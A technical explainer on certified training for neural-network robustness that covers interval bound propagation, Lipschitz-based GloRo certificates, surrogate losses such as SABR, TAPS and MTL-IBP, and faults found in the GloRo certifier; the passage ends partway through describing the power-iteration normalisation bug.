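# Certification code inside the training loss: how robustness bounds go wrong unnoticed, and how to check them

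## What a certifier does inside a training loss

Certified training trains a neural network so that a program can afterwards prove that its predictions are stable under small changes to the input. It addresses a weakness discovered in classifiers a little over a decade ago. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) traces the discovery to two groups working independently. Biggio and colleagues showed that an attacker could evade support vector machines and neural networks by adding a calculated disturbance to the input. Szegedy and colleagues found the same weakness in deep image classifiers and named the disturbed inputs adversarial examples. The disturbance can be invisible and still change the predicted class, and ordinary testing rarely finds it because it seldom arises by chance.

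Many of the defences that followed worked against the attacks known at the time but failed against better ones. Certified training replaces the attack with a proof. Its central component is a training-time certifier, which is code inside the loss function (the quantity that training reduces) that computes a limit on how badly the network can behave near each training input. The same code often computes the robustness figure that researchers publish.

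### Robustness and the margin

A classifier computes a score f_i(x) for each class i and predicts the class with the highest score. A robustness claim has a perturbation radius ε, which is the largest input change the claim covers, and a norm, which is the rule for measuring that change. Under the ℓ∞ norm, each pixel may change independently by up to ε. Under the ℓ2, or Euclidean, norm, ε limits the straight-line distance between the original and perturbed images, so a large change to one pixel reduces how much the others can change.

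Leino, Wang and Fredrikson (2021), in *Globally-Robust Neural Networks*, give the standard definition. A classifier F is robust at x with radius ε if

> F(x′) = F(x) for every x′ with ‖x − x′‖ ≤ ε.

The margin is the score of one class j minus the score of a competing class i, or f_j − f_i. Here j is the predicted class when checking whether the prediction is stable, and the correct class when checking whether it is both stable and correct. The difference matters because, as Brau and colleagues point out, a network that is confidently wrong at x can still have a valid certificate there. The prediction stays the same as long as every margin stays positive, so robustness at x depends only on the smallest margin across all competing classes and all inputs within ε of x.

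The smallest margin is very hard to compute exactly. Most of these networks use the ReLU function, which passes positive values through and replaces negative ones with zero, and for ReLU networks the exact problem is NP-complete. De Palma (2026), in *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, gives the worst-case running time of verification algorithms as exponential in the size of the network. In practice, people approximate the smallest margin from above or from below.

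An attack approximates the minimum margin within ε of x from above. Projected gradient descent (PGD) starts at a point in this region, repeatedly steps in the direction that raises the loss, and moves back inside whenever a step leaves the region. The input it ends on is within ε of x, so the margin there can't be lower than the true minimum. A negative margin therefore disproves robustness, while a positive one means only that the attack failed to find a counterexample. In *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018) show a handwritten "eight" on which 200 PGD steps with 10 random restarts found no counterexample, although exhaustive search at the same radius found an input that the network classified as a "two".

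A certificate uses a lower bound on the margin over all inputs within ε. If that bound is positive, no adversarial example exists there. On a test set, adversarial accuracy is the share of inputs still classified correctly after a given attack, and certified accuracy (some papers write VRA, for verified robust accuracy) is the share both classified correctly and certified. The true robust accuracy lies between the two. For the network of Leino and colleagues on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, certified accuracy at an ℓ2 radius of 1.58 was 62.8% and accuracy under the PGD attack was 81.9%, so it is unknown whether the network is robust on about 19% of the test inputs.

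The gap depends heavily on how the network was trained. In *CTBENCH*, Mao, Balauca and Vechev (2025) trained an MNIST network against PGD attacks at an ℓ∞ radius of 0.1 and measured 98.97% adversarial accuracy. Its certified accuracy was roughly zero, because the verifier proved none of the first ten images robust when given 1,000 seconds per image. They also trained a network of the same architecture with interval bounds, which reached 98.26% certified and 98.27% adversarial accuracy. The first network may well be robust on most of those digits, but the verifier could not prove it.

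All of this assumes that the lower bound really is one. Some vocabulary keeps the possible failures apart:

- A bound is valid if the true worst case never violates it, which for a lower bound on the margin means lying at or below the true minimum.
- A bound is tight if it is numerically close to the true worst case, on whichever side.
- A program is sound if it never certifies an input that is not robust.
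- A verifier, meaning a separate program run on the finished network, is complete if, given enough time, it decides every case.

### Interval bound propagation

Interval bound propagation (IBP) is the way to get a lower bound that takes the least computation. It starts from the input, where each coordinate lies between x − ε and x + ε, and computes a lower and an upper limit for every neuron, layer by layer.

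Gowal and colleagues handle a linear layer, one that computes Wz + b from a weight matrix W and an offset b, by rewriting each interval as a centre c (the midpoint) and a radius r (half the width). The layer then transforms them as

> new centre = Wc + b
> new radius = |W| r

where |W| is W with every entry made positive. The absolute value does the essential work. A negative weight turns an input's upper limit into a contribution to the output's lower limit, but it widens the output interval just as much as a positive weight of the same size. The new limits are the centre minus and plus the radius. ReLU is easier: it never decreases as its input grows, so one applies it to the lower limit and to the upper limit separately.

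A small example network has two inputs, x1 and x2, two hidden neurons and two classes, A and B. The hidden neurons are h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2) and h2 = ReLU(x1 − x2), and the scores are f_A = h1 + h2 and f_B = 2·h2. The input is (0.6, 0.5), the correct class is A, and ε is 0.1 in the ℓ∞ norm. Each hidden neuron has weights of size 1 on both inputs, so the interval for its value before the ReLU has a radius of 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.2.

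| Quantity | Value at the input | Interval from IBP |
|---|---|---|
| x1 | 0.6 | 0.5 to 0.7 |
| x2 | 0.5 | 0.4 to 0.6 |
| x1 + x2 | 1.1 | 0.9 to 1.3 |
| x1 − x2 | 0.1 | −0.1 to 0.3 |
| h1 | 1.1 | 0.9 to 1.3 |
| h2 | 0.1 | 0 to 0.3 |
| f_A | 1.2 | 0.9 to 1.6 |
| f_B | 0.2 | 0 to 0.6 |

The lowest possible f_A minus the highest possible f_B gives a margin of at least 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.3, which is positive, so the input is certified. We can get a tighter bound without extra computation, because the margin f_A − f_B is itself a linear function of the hidden neurons, here h1 − h2. Bounding that function directly gives a margin of at least 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6. Gowal and colleagues merged the last layer with the margin in this way and found a small but consistent improvement.

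The true minimum over the box is 0.8, reached at x2 = 0.4. IBP gives a lower value because it treats the neurons as if they could reach their extremes independently. In fact, h1 = 0.9 requires x1 = 0.5 and h2 = 0.3 requires x1 = 0.7, so no single input produces both. The error is safe because it only underestimates the minimum, but it tends to grow with depth.

During training, the bounds replace the ordinary scores in the loss. Cross-entropy, the usual classification loss, depends on the scores only through the margins of the correct class, and it rises when any of them shrinks. With two classes it equals ln(1 + e^(−margin)). In the example, the loss is 0.31 at the undisturbed input (margin 1.0), the true worst-case loss is 0.37 (margin 0.8), and the loss computed from the IBP bound is 0.44 (margin 0.6). Valid lower bounds on all the margins always give an upper bound on the worst-case loss,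 as De Palma, Durand and colleagues (2024) set out for the general case in *On Using Certified Training towards Empirical Robustness*. An attack instead gives a lower bound on the worst-case loss.

Every step in the calculation is differentiable almost everywhere, so gradients can flow back through it to the weights. In the radius rule, the slope of |W| r with respect to a single weight is the sign of that weight times the incoming radius, so a training step that raises the margin bound tends to shrink the weights that widen the intervals most. Gowal and colleagues saw this on a toy problem, where the interval box started far larger than the set of outputs it enclosed and tightened around it during training. They could not apply the bound at full strength from the start, so they began with ε at zero and the ordinary loss alone, then slowly raised ε and the weight on the bounded loss.

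Most methods that bound a network more tightly than IBP produce worse networks when used in training. *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos, 2026) reports that the best-performing methods for ℓ∞ perturbations still use IBP.

### The Lipschitz certificate

A second design makes no use of intervals. It relies on a Lipschitz constant, a number limiting how fast a function's output can change per unit of change in its input. Suppose L_ij is such a limit for the margin between classes j and i. Moving the input by at most ε can then lower that margin by at most εL_ij, and the prediction j is safe if

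> f_j(x) − f_i(x) > ε L_ij for every other class i.

The left side uses only the ordinary scores at x. The right side doesn't depend on x, so after training you can compute it once and reuse it for every input.

Leino and colleagues get the constant by multiplication. In the Euclidean norm, the Lipschitz constant of a linear layer is its spectral norm, the largest factor by which its matrix can stretch a vector. ReLU never increases the distance between two points, so it contributes a factor of 1. When layers follow one another their constants multiply, and the product of the spectral norms limits the whole network. For the last layer only the difference between two rows of the matrix matters, one row for each class being compared. Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025), in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, write the resulting constant, for a network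 with weight matrices M₁ to Mₙ, as

> L_ij = ‖M₁‖ × … × ‖Mₙ₋₁‖ × ‖(row j of Mₙ) − (row i of Mₙ)‖.

The same check can be run on the small network from before, with ε = 0.1 now measured as Euclidean distance. The first layer stretches every vector by exactly √2. The last layer's rows are (1, 1) for A and (0, 2) for B, and their difference, (1, −1), has length √2. L is the product of these two factors, 2, so the margin can fall by at most 0.2, and a margin of 1.0 passes. Dividing the margin by L gives the largest radius the check can certify, 0.5. That radius is exact here, because both scores equal 1.2 at the point (0.6, 0), which is 0.5 away. On most networks, the product overstates the true constant, often by a great deal, so the certified radius is too small.

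The choice of constant also affects the check. Leino and colleagues first present a version that gives each score its own constant and adds the two, K_i + K_j. This assumes that the predicted class's score falls as fast as it can while the competitor's rises as fast as it can. In the example, the sum is about 4.83 and the certifiable radius drops from 0.5 to 0.21. Brau and colleagues use one constant L for the entire vector of scores. In the Euclidean norm, the divisor must then be √2·L, because two scores can change at once. Each version is correct, but it is a mistake to combine the constant from one with the divisor from another.

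The part of the design that makes it trainable is an extra class meaning "not robust", written ⊥. Its score is

> f_⊥(x) = max over i ≠ j of ( f_i(x) + ε L_ij )

where j is the predicted class. This is the score of the most dangerous competitor after crediting it with the largest gain on j that ε allows. If f_j still beats it, the instrumented network, which its authors call a GloRo Net, predicts j and the prediction is certified. Otherwise ⊥ wins and the network abstains. In the example f_⊥ is 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.4, well below the 1.2 of class A.

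Training then needs no special loss. Each label is a list with a 1 at the correct class and 0 elsewhere. One appends another 0, since ⊥ is never the right answer, and minimises cross-entropy as usual. In the example, adding ⊥ as a third score raises the loss from 0.31 to 0.60. Gradient descent can reduce the loss by raising the score of A or by lowering L, so training flattens the network wherever steepness doesn't help reduce the loss. Leino and colleagues report Lipschitz bounds several orders of magnitude smaller than those of conventionally trained networks, which is why a global constant is usable here.

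### The same function, called twice

The following pseudocode has the interval version in mind, but the structure is common to both designs.

```
function margin_bounds(net, x, y, eps):
    # lower bound on f_y - f_i over all inputs within eps of x,
    # for every class i other than y
    ...
```

# training
for x, y in training_set:
    m = margin_bounds(net, x, y, eps)     # bound computed here
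    loss = cross_entropy(scores: 0 for class y, -m for the others;
                         label: y)
    gradients = differentiate(loss, net.weights)

# passes back through margin_bounds
    update(net.weights, gradients)

# evaluation
certified = 0
for x, y in test_set:
    m = margin_bounds(net, x, y, eps)     # same function, no gradients
    if every entry of m > 0:
        certified = certified + 1
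publish certified / size(test_set)
```

A GloRo Net differs mainly in that the model itself outputs the ⊥ score. In *gloro*, Leino, Wang and Fredrikson's software library for the method, both the loss and the certified accuracy use the score from that output. The library's `vra` metric is ordinary accuracy computed on the same output. An input counts as an error if ⊥ has the highest score, so every input counted as correct is also certified.

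In the training loop, the function provides a signal for changing the weights. Nobody publishes this m, which is useful if raising it makes the network more robust and easier to certify. Raising a bound that is somewhat wrong can still have this effect. Many recent methods train on a surrogate loss that approximates the worst case without bounding it, and Mao and colleagues describe these methods as more effective than training on sound bounds.

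In the evaluation loop, each bound that passes the comparison with zero is used as evidence that no adversarial example exists within ε of a particular image. The weights no longer change, so training can't compensate for an error in the bound. The bound therefore has to be valid for these weights and for every input it certifies.

Leino and colleagues drew this distinction themselves. They estimate spectral norms by the power method, which repeatedly multiplies a vector by the matrix and its transpose until it aligns with the direction of greatest stretch. Running it to convergence at every training step would be slow, so they run a few iterations and carry the vector over to the next step. They concede that this may not give an upper bound, but call that "inconsequential" as long as one computes a true upper bound after training. In the gloro library, `refresh_iterates()` does this computation.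 The training routine calls it at the end by default, but a user who turns that default off has to call it manually before certifying anything.

Speed is the main reason for using one function in both places. A GloRo Net certified the whole CIFAR-10 test set, 10,000 small colour photographs, in 0.4 seconds. IBP takes about as much computation as running the network twice. The exact solver that Gowal and colleagues used for their smaller networks had a limit of ten minutes per image. They used it despite the extra time because a network trained on one kind of bound tends to be easy to verify with that bound and no other, which would have made comparisons between methods unfair. The solver also improved their own results. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 2/255, the IBP bounds gave an error rate of at most 55.88%, and the solver lowered that figure to 49.98%. On a reduced version of ImageNet, a much larger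 image collection, the solver was too slow, so the error rate they published, 93.87%, came from the IBP bounds alone.

For current IBP-based methods, a separate complete verifier usually produces the published figure, but the fast bounds are still used in evaluation. Complete verification takes too much compute to run on every candidate network, so Kaulen and colleagues use certified accuracy from fast incomplete verification to guide their search over training settings.

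Lipschitz-based certificates have separated the two roles less, since they use the same formula in the loss and in the published check. Tobler and colleagues, who found exploitable faults in the original GloRo code, kept the fast estimate in training but wrote a second program to compute the Lipschitz bounds afterward, when there is time for a slower method backed by a proof.

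## A valid bound and a tight bound are different things

People usually compare two lower bounds on a margin by size. The higher one is tighter and certifies more inputs, so it looks better. The comparison assumes that both bounds are valid, and a network with a single input is enough to show how it goes wrong when one of them isn't. Let the margin of the correct class over its only competitor be

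> f(x) = 1.2 − ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x)

and take the input 0.5 with ε = 1, so that x can lie anywhere from −0.5 to 1.5. One of the two ReLUs is always zero, which makes f(x) the same as 1.2 − |x|. The margin is 0.7 at the input and falls to its true minimum, −0.3, at x = 1.5. The network misclassifies every x above 1.2, so it isn't robust here.

IBP puts ReLU(x) between 0 and 1.5 and ReLU(−x) between 0 and 0.5. Subtracting both upper limits from 1.2 gives a lower bound of −0.8. This bound is valid but loose, because x cannot be 1.5 and −0.5 at once. The code correctly issues no certificate.

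Now suppose the programmer mistakes the radius of the box for its full width, so the code propagates the interval from 0 to 1. ReLU(x) is then at most 1, ReLU(−x) is 0, and the bound is +0.2. Because the bound is positive, the code certifies the input, although x = 1.5 lies within ε and is misclassified. Every line after the first is correct, and 0.2 is the exact minimum over the smaller interval, but it is not a valid bound for the stated radius ε.

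| Calculation | Margin | Loss | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the input itself | 0.7 | 0.40 | none |
| True minimum | −0.3 | 0.85 | not robust |
| Correct IBP | −0.8 | 1.17 | no certificate |
| IBP with half the radius | +0.2 | 0.60 | false certificate |

One bound is 0.5 above the true value and the other is 0.5 below it, so they score the same on any accuracy measure that ignores the sign of the error.

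A developer who doesn't know the true minimum sees the bound rise from −0.8 to +0.2 and the certified accuracy rise with it. A better valid method would also raise both. For this network, one such method bounds each ReLU from above by a sloping line instead of a flat one. The two lines add up to 0.75 + 0.5x, which is at most 1.5, so the margin bound becomes −0.3, the true minimum. A valid method can therefore raise the bound by at most 0.5 here, while the bug raises it by 1.0. On a network of realistic size, nobody knows the largest increase a valid method could achieve.

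### What gradient descent needs from a bound

The faulty bound may still train the network well. If we replace the 1.2 with a trainable weight b, the true minimum is b − 1.5, correct IBP gives b − 2, and the faulty code gives b − 1. All three rise by one when b rises by one, so training on any of them increases b, though the slope of the loss differs somewhat in size. At b = 1.2, that size is 0.57 for the true minimum, 0.69 for IBP and 0.45 for the faulty code.

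The network becomes robust once b passes 1.5. The faulty code starts certifying it at b = 1, so its certificates are false between 1 and 1.5. But cross-entropy keeps falling after the margin turns positive, so training may well push b past 1.5. The certificate is then true, even though the bound is still 0.5 too high. Correct IBP doesn't certify the network until b reaches 2.

Training with a valid but loose bound also lowers ordinary accuracy, because the network has to become flatter than robustness requires to bring the bound above zero. The looseness builds up quickly. Müller, Eckert and colleagues (2022), in *Certified Training*, found that most linear and convolutional layers widen an interval box by a factor of between 10 and 100. Researchers therefore began to look for losses that are closer to the true worst-case loss but aren't guaranteed to be upper bounds on it.

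### Three losses that give up validity on purpose

Müller and colleagues proposed SABR (Small Adversarial Bounding Regions). It first runs a PGD attack inside the full region. It then chooses a smaller radius λε, with λ between 0 and 1, and moves the attack's end point inwards just far enough for a box of that radius to fit inside the full region. It then applies ordinary IBP to the small box.

In the example with λ = 0.5, an attack that starts to the right of zero ends at 1.5. SABR then moves the centre to 1.0, and IBP on the interval from 0.5 to 1.5 gives −0.3, the exact answer. An attack that starts to the left of zero ends at −0.5, because the margin falls in that direction too. The small box then covers −0.5 to 0.5, and IBP gives +0.2. This happens for one random start in four. SABR loses validity when it picks the small box, because the worst input may lie outside it. The IBP bound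 is still valid for every input inside the box.

On CIFAR-10 at ε = 2/255, SABR's bound loses its validity for a second reason, a step called ReLU shrinking. Kaulen and colleagues describe this step as multiplying the interval limits by a constant below 1 before each activation. With a constant of 0.8, even the well-placed box from 0.5 to 1.5 yields a margin of 0 instead of −0.3.

TAPS (Training via Adversarial Propagation through Subnetworks), from *Connecting Certified and Adversarial Training* (Mao, Müller and colleagues, 2023), splits the network in two. It uses IBP on the first part to get a box of intermediate values, then runs a PGD attack inside that box through the second part, once for each competing class. The IBP stage overestimates how bad the worst case is, while the attack may underestimate it. The design relies on these two errors partly cancelling.

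The example can be cut just before the ReLUs. IBP then reports that z₁ = x lies between −0.5 and 1.5 and that z₂ = −x lies between −1.5 and 0.5, and it drops the link between the two. The attack looks for the lowest value of 1.2 − ReLU(z₁) − ReLU(z₂) in this rectangle. Where it ends depends on where it starts, since a ReLU with a negative input has no slope to follow:

| Random start | Share of starts | Margin found |
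|---|---|---|
| z₁ positive, z₂ negative | 9 in 16 | −0.3 |
| both positive | 3 in 16 | −0.8 |
| both negative | 3 in 16 | 1.2 |
| z₁ negative, z₂ positive | 1 in 16 | 0.7 |

The bounds in the two lower rows are invalid. In TAPS, the box that reaches the second part of the network is valid, but the attack inside it is only a search and can miss the worst case. The full method has to multiply this loss by the plain IBP loss to reach high certified accuracy. On MNIST at ε = 0.3, the standard combination reached 93.62% certified accuracy. Training on the TAPS loss alone gave 17.5%, measured on the part of the test set that the verifier could process in two days.

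MTL-IBP is the simplest of the three. De Palma, Bunel and colleagues (2023), in *Expressive Losses for Verified Robustness via Convex Combinations*, run an attack and IBP separately and average the two losses:

> L = (1 − α) · L_attack + α · L_IBP

L_attack is the cross-entropy at the point the attack found, L_IBP is the cross-entropy computed from the IBP bounds, and α lies between 0 and 1. The true worst-case loss is at least the attack loss and at most the IBP loss, so their weighted average can land on either side of it. With α = 0.5 and an attack that finds x = 1.5, the example gives 1.01, which is above the true 0.85. If the attack ends at x = −0.5, the result is 0.79, which is below it. For any α below 1, the average is therefore not guaranteed to be a valid bound, although the IBP term still is and can be read separately.

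In practice α can be very small. The best trade-offs on CIFAR-10 came at α between 0.001 and 0.01 for ε = 2/255 and around 0.5 for ε = 8/255. At the smaller radius, MTL-IBP also runs its attack over a larger region than the one later certified, so even the attack term may exceed the true worst-case loss at ε.

In the TAPS paper, Mao and colleagues compared several such losses with the exact worst-case loss on MNIST test images, using a network small enough for an exact solver. IBP never underestimated the worst case. SABR's mean error was about a sixth of IBP's, and TAPS's was about a fifth of SABR's, but neither SABR nor TAPS guarantees an upper bound.

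There is only weak evidence that these methods train better because their losses are closer to the true worst-case loss. De Palma and colleagues varied the mixing parameter of SABR, MTL-IBP and a close relative on CIFAR-10, and estimated the worst-case loss by running a verifier for 15 seconds per competing class. The setting with the best results was often not the one whose loss was closest to this estimate. The losses at the best settings were above the estimate at 2/255 and below it at 8/255. The estimate is itself an upper bound, so the 8/255 result doesn't prove that those losses were below the true worst case.

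### How the surrogates compare with plain IBP

None of these losses can certify anything, so a separate verifier has to. *CTBENCH*, the benchmark by Mao and colleagues, uses MN-BaB, which bounds the network more tightly than IBP. Where that isn't enough, MN-BaB splits the problem at individual ReLUs and bounds each piece. In the example, a split at x = 0 is enough. Even plain IBP then gives lower bounds of 0.7 for the left piece and −0.3 for the right, and the smaller of the two is the exact minimum.

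The four methods below use the same architecture, verifier and tuning procedure on CIFAR-10. Natural accuracy is the share of unperturbed images that the network classifies correctly.

| Training loss | Natural, 2/255 | Certified, 2/255 | Natural, 8/255 | Certified, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 67.49% | 55.99% | 48.51% | 35.28% |
| SABR | 77.86% | 63.61% | 52.71% | 35.34% |
| TAPS | 74.44% | 61.27% | 49.96% | 35.25% |
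| MTL-IBP | 78.82% | 64.41% | 54.28% | 35.41% |

At the small radius, giving up validity in training raises certified accuracy by 5 to 8 points and natural accuracy by more than that, except for TAPS, which gains about 7 points in certified accuracy and 5 in natural accuracy. At the large radius, certified accuracy is nearly unchanged, with TAPS slightly below IBP, while natural accuracy rises by 1.5 to 6 points.

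Each row is a single point on a tunable trade-off, and Kaulen and colleagues object that CTBENCH often tuned for certified accuracy, which lowered natural accuracy. They compared whole trade-off curves instead, and found that recent progress was smaller than claimed, especially at larger radii. They also found that SABR tends to do best when natural accuracy matters most, and MTL-IBP when certified accuracy matters most.

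The gains depend on the verifier. In the TAPS experiments on CIFAR-10, using the attack for more of the network raised certified accuracy only when MN-BaB was the verifier. If a verifier that uses less compute had been used on the same networks, the unsound loss would have looked like a mistake.

### Tighter valid bounds often train worse

Using a tighter bound that is still valid seems an obvious way to avoid all this. Several relaxations, which are simplified outer descriptions of what a layer can output, provide such bounds. Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues (2021), in *On the Paradox of Certified Training*, trained the same convolutional network on MNIST with five of them and certified each network at ε = 0.3 with the relaxation used to train it. They had first measured each relaxation's tightness by how many images it could certify on an ordinary network as the radius grew.

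| Relaxation | Tightness | Certified after training | Continuous | Low sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 0.73 | 86.8% | yes | yes |
| hBox | 1.76 | 83.7% | no | yes |
| CROWN-IBP (R) | 2.15 | 75.4% | no | no |
| DeepZ | 3.00 | 69.8% | yes | no |
| CROWN | 3.36 | 70.2% | no | no |

Every relaxation in the table is valid, yet training with the loosest gives the best results. The problem with the tighter ones must lie in the search for weights, not in what the bounds can express. hBox is provably tighter than IBP on every network, so with whatever weights IBP training finds, hBox would certify at least as many images as IBP does. Jovanović and colleagues prove that, with a perfect optimiser, a strictly tighter relaxation could never do worse.

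They trace it to two properties. One is continuity, meaning that a small change in the weights causes only a small change in the bound. CROWN's bound is not continuous. CROWN encloses each ReLU whose input interval contains zero between two lines, and it switches the lower line depending on whether the interval extends further below or above zero. For the network ReLU(x + w) + 1 with x between −1 and 1, CROWN's lower bound is 1 as long as w is zero or negative, but drops to about 0 as soon as w is slightly positive. The true minimum is 1 in both cases, so the bound stays valid, but the gradient does not reflect the drop.

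The other property is sensitivity, or how complicated the bound is as a function of the weights. If the first layer's weights shift along a fixed direction, the IBP bounds are piecewise linear however deep the network is. DeepZ divides by the width of an interval at each unstable ReLU, and these fractions multiply from layer to layer. With three linear layers of 100 neurons each, the result in the worst case is a ratio of polynomials of degree up to 60,000. Such functions tend to have many local optima where gradient descent gets stuck.

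A pattern across five relaxations is weak evidence of causation, and it has exceptions. On a fully connected network for FashionMNIST, a set of clothing images, CROWN-IBP (R) beat IBP by 41.1% to 40.4%. A second experiment is more convincing. Jovanović and colleagues deliberately loosened IBP, then added jumps that always made the bound tighter than the loosened version without them. At one setting, the version without jumps reached 73.4%. A few jumps raised this to 78.3%, presumably because they tightened the bound, but very many jumps lowered it to 11.3%, about what guessing among ten digits would achieve.

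Later work suggests that the paradox comes more from the optimiser than from the bounds. In *Gaussian Loss Smoothing Enables Certified Training with Tight Convex Relaxations*, Balauca, Müller and colleagues (2024) averaged the loss over small random changes to the weights, which removes the jumps and makes poor local optima shallower. With ordinary gradients, IBP reached 91.23% certified accuracy and DeepPoly, which is mathematically the same relaxation as CROWN, reached 90.04%. With smoothing, DeepPoly rose to 91.88% and IBP fell to 90.46%. The tighter relaxation therefore came out ahead, but its best result beats IBP's best by only 0.65 percentage points. Too much smoothing also flattens the loss and removes the minimum that training is meant to find.

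CROWN-IBP, which mixes the two kinds of bound during training, further complicates the comparison. On CIFAR-10 in CTBENCH, it beats IBP at 2/255 (57.11% to 55.99%) but loses to it at 8/255 (32.59% to 35.28%).

Training can get worse after a correct change that tightens the bound, and an invalid bound can improve it. The quality of the trained network is therefore very poor evidence of whether the bound is valid.

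### Declared and accidental unsoundness

SABR with an unlucky attack and the code with the halved radius both produce +0.2 for the same input, but only the halved radius is a bug. Müller and colleagues state that SABR generally does not give a sound over-approximation, and the abstract of the TAPS paper calls TAPS unsound. Their unsoundness is declared, meaning that the designers know which step breaks the guarantee, tell the reader, and leave certification to another program. The halved radius makes the code accidentally unsound, because the programmer believes that +0.2 is a lower bound and will use it as one.

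Even when a loss is deliberately not a valid bound, some of its parts should still be valid. IBP within SABR should be valid for the small box (when ReLU shrinking is off), the box TAPS computes at the cut should contain every value that can occur there, and the IBP term in MTL-IBP should be valid for the full region. If an MTL-IBP implementation halves the radius in its IBP term by mistake, this contradicts no claim about the loss as a whole, because nobody claimed that the loss bounds the worst case. Someone who writes such a loss can document the narrower claims about its parts, so that a violation of one counts as a bug.

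This code does sometimes contain undeclared faults. While reimplementing the published methods, Mao and colleagues found problems with batch normalisation, a layer that rescales values using statistics of the current batch of images. Some implementations computed the natural loss with one set of statistics and the robust loss with another, so the two losses in a single training step were in effect computed on different networks. They add that only a careful reading of each implementation would have revealed this. They report that it harmed training, but it need not invalidate any certificate if a separate verifier checks the finished network with its statistics fixed.

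### When the training code may be unsound

That last point is the main argument for tolerance. A certificate is a statement about one fixed set of weights and one input region, and its truth doesn't depend on how the weights were produced. If a sound verifier checks the final network, the training loss can be a surrogate, an estimate or even a buggy bound, and at worst the network will be less robust or harder to verify. Leino and colleagues reasoned this way about their unconverged spectral norms, and the results in CTBENCH show how much this freedom can improve accuracy. I see no good reply to this argument as long as the verifier is sound and runs on every input for which someone claims a certificate.

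That condition often fails in deployment. Verifying a test set proves nothing about new images. To certify a new image, the system has to compute a bound while it is running, and complete verification is usually too slow for that. A GloRo Net computes the bound with the formula from its loss, so an invalid bound leads directly to a false certificate for an input that no one will check again.

Even without bugs, the unsound losses are less suited to this use because, as De Palma and colleagues note, they were developed around branch-and-bound verifiers like MN-BaB, which run after training. A system that must certify quickly may do better with a sound loss, at lower natural accuracy. But the disadvantage of the unsound losses varies. On TinyImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes, and on a reduced ImageNet, MTL-IBP and related losses beat earlier published certified accuracies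 even without a complete verifier.

A developer can also keep two versions of the bound, a fast one for the loss and a sound one for everything that reaches a user, as Tobler and colleagues did. This is safe only if the deployed program can't call the fast version by accident. That mistake is easy to make when both functions have the same signature and return something named `lower_bound`, so the names should make clear which one may be used to issue certificates.

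## Three faults in a published certifier

While writing their replacement for GloRo's certification code, Tobler and colleagues found three ways to make the GloRo library certify inputs that are not robust. They reported two to the developers as bugs (issues 8 and 9 in the project's public repository). The third comes from rounding, which they consider inevitable in a certifier that uses floating-point arithmetic.

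GloRo certifies a prediction j if its margin over every other class i exceeds εL_ij, and all three faults corrupt this comparison. Two make L_ij too small, and the other leaves out competing classes.

### Power iteration approaches the norm from below

L_ij is a product of spectral norms. Murray (2026) notes in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* that programs can't compute these norms exactly and have to approximate them from below or from above. GloRo uses power iteration, which approximates them from below. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026) calls power iteration the standard way to estimate a linear layer's Lipschitz constant, and training code can use it because gradients pass through it.

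```
function norm_estimate(M, v, steps):
    repeat steps times:
        v = transpose(M) * (M * v)
        v = v / length(v)
    return length(M * v) / length(v)
```

Each pass enlarges the part of v that lies along the direction M stretches most, relative to the rest of v. The returned ratio is the factor by which M stretches the final v. The spectral norm is the largest factor by which M stretches any vector, so the ratio can't exceed it at any step. Like a PGD attack, power iteration finds one bad vector but can't rule out a worse one.

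The matrix M = diag(2, 1) doubles the first coordinate and leaves the second unchanged, so its spectral norm is 2. The vector v starts at (0.01, 1), and each step multiplies its first coordinate by 4 relative to its second. The last column gives the radius a certifier would accept for a margin of 1 if it used the estimate as L.

| Steps | Direction of v | Estimate | Certified radius |
|---|---|---|---|
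| 0 | (0.01, 1) | 1.000 | 1.00 |
| 1 | (0.04, 1) | 1.002 | 1.00 |
| 2 | (0.16, 1) | 1.037 | 0.96 |
| 3 | (0.64, 1) | 1.368 | 0.73 |
| 4 | (2.56, 1) | 1.898 | 0.53 |
| 5 | (10.24, 1) | 1.993 | 0.50 |

The true radius is 0.5, so stopping after three steps overstates it by 46%. A rule that stops once the estimate changes by less than 1% would do worse. The first step changes the estimate by only 0.2%, so the rule would stop there with half the true norm. If v starts at exactly (0, 1), the estimate stays at 1 forever. A random start is very unlikely to be exactly (0, 1), and starting close to it only delays convergence.

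Convergence is slower when the largest stretch factor is closer to the next one. In this example the largest is twice the next, so convergence is fast. A technical blog post, *How Many Power Iteration Steps do 1-Lipschitz Networks Need?* (2025), works out a hard case in which one factor is 1 and all the others are slightly smaller. For a network of 27 such layers with 65,536 inputs each, getting the overall constant within 10% takes at least 1,000 steps per layer, and getting it within 1% takes at least 10,000. These figures are derived for the largest eigenvalue of MᵀM. The norm is its square root and has about half the relative error, so roughly half as many steps would be enough. Errors also multiply across layers, so if each of the 27 layers is 1% too low, the product is 24% too low.

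These matrices are constructed, and the post doesn't audit any published network. But it argues that trained networks could well end up near the hard case, since training optimises them "against" power iteration. A plausible mechanism is that the gradient reaches the weights only through the one vector v found so far, so training shrinks the strongest direction until the next is nearly as strong, which is when power iteration is slowest.

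The post also proves a limit on how many steps convergence can take, given how much of the starting vector lies along the top direction. For one layer with 65,536 inputs and a random start, the formula gives about 1,040 steps to bring the eigenvalue estimate within 1% of the true value, with 99% probability. Raising the estimate to cover that 1% would give an upper bound with a known chance of being wrong. This is much better than an estimate of unknown quality, but it isn't a proof, and the chances of failure add up over the layers.

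Running `refresh_iterates()` before certification probably removes most of the error for ordinary networks. But even a converged estimate is a lower bound on the norm, and Leino and colleagues relied on a true upper bound when they defended the use of loose estimates in training.

Other designs share the problem. Brau and colleagues describe layers that divide their weights by a power-iteration estimate of the norm to make the layer's Lipschitz constant 1. If the estimate for diag(2, 1) came from the third step, the divided layer would still have a constant of 1.46, and a certificate that assumed 1 would overstate robustness by the same factor.

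### A constant in the normalisation (issue 8)

Working from below is a weakness of the method itself, but issue 8 is a coding error. Dividing v by its length fails if the length is zero, so GloRo adds a small constant:

> v ← MᵀMv / (‖MᵀMv‖ + 10⁻⁹)

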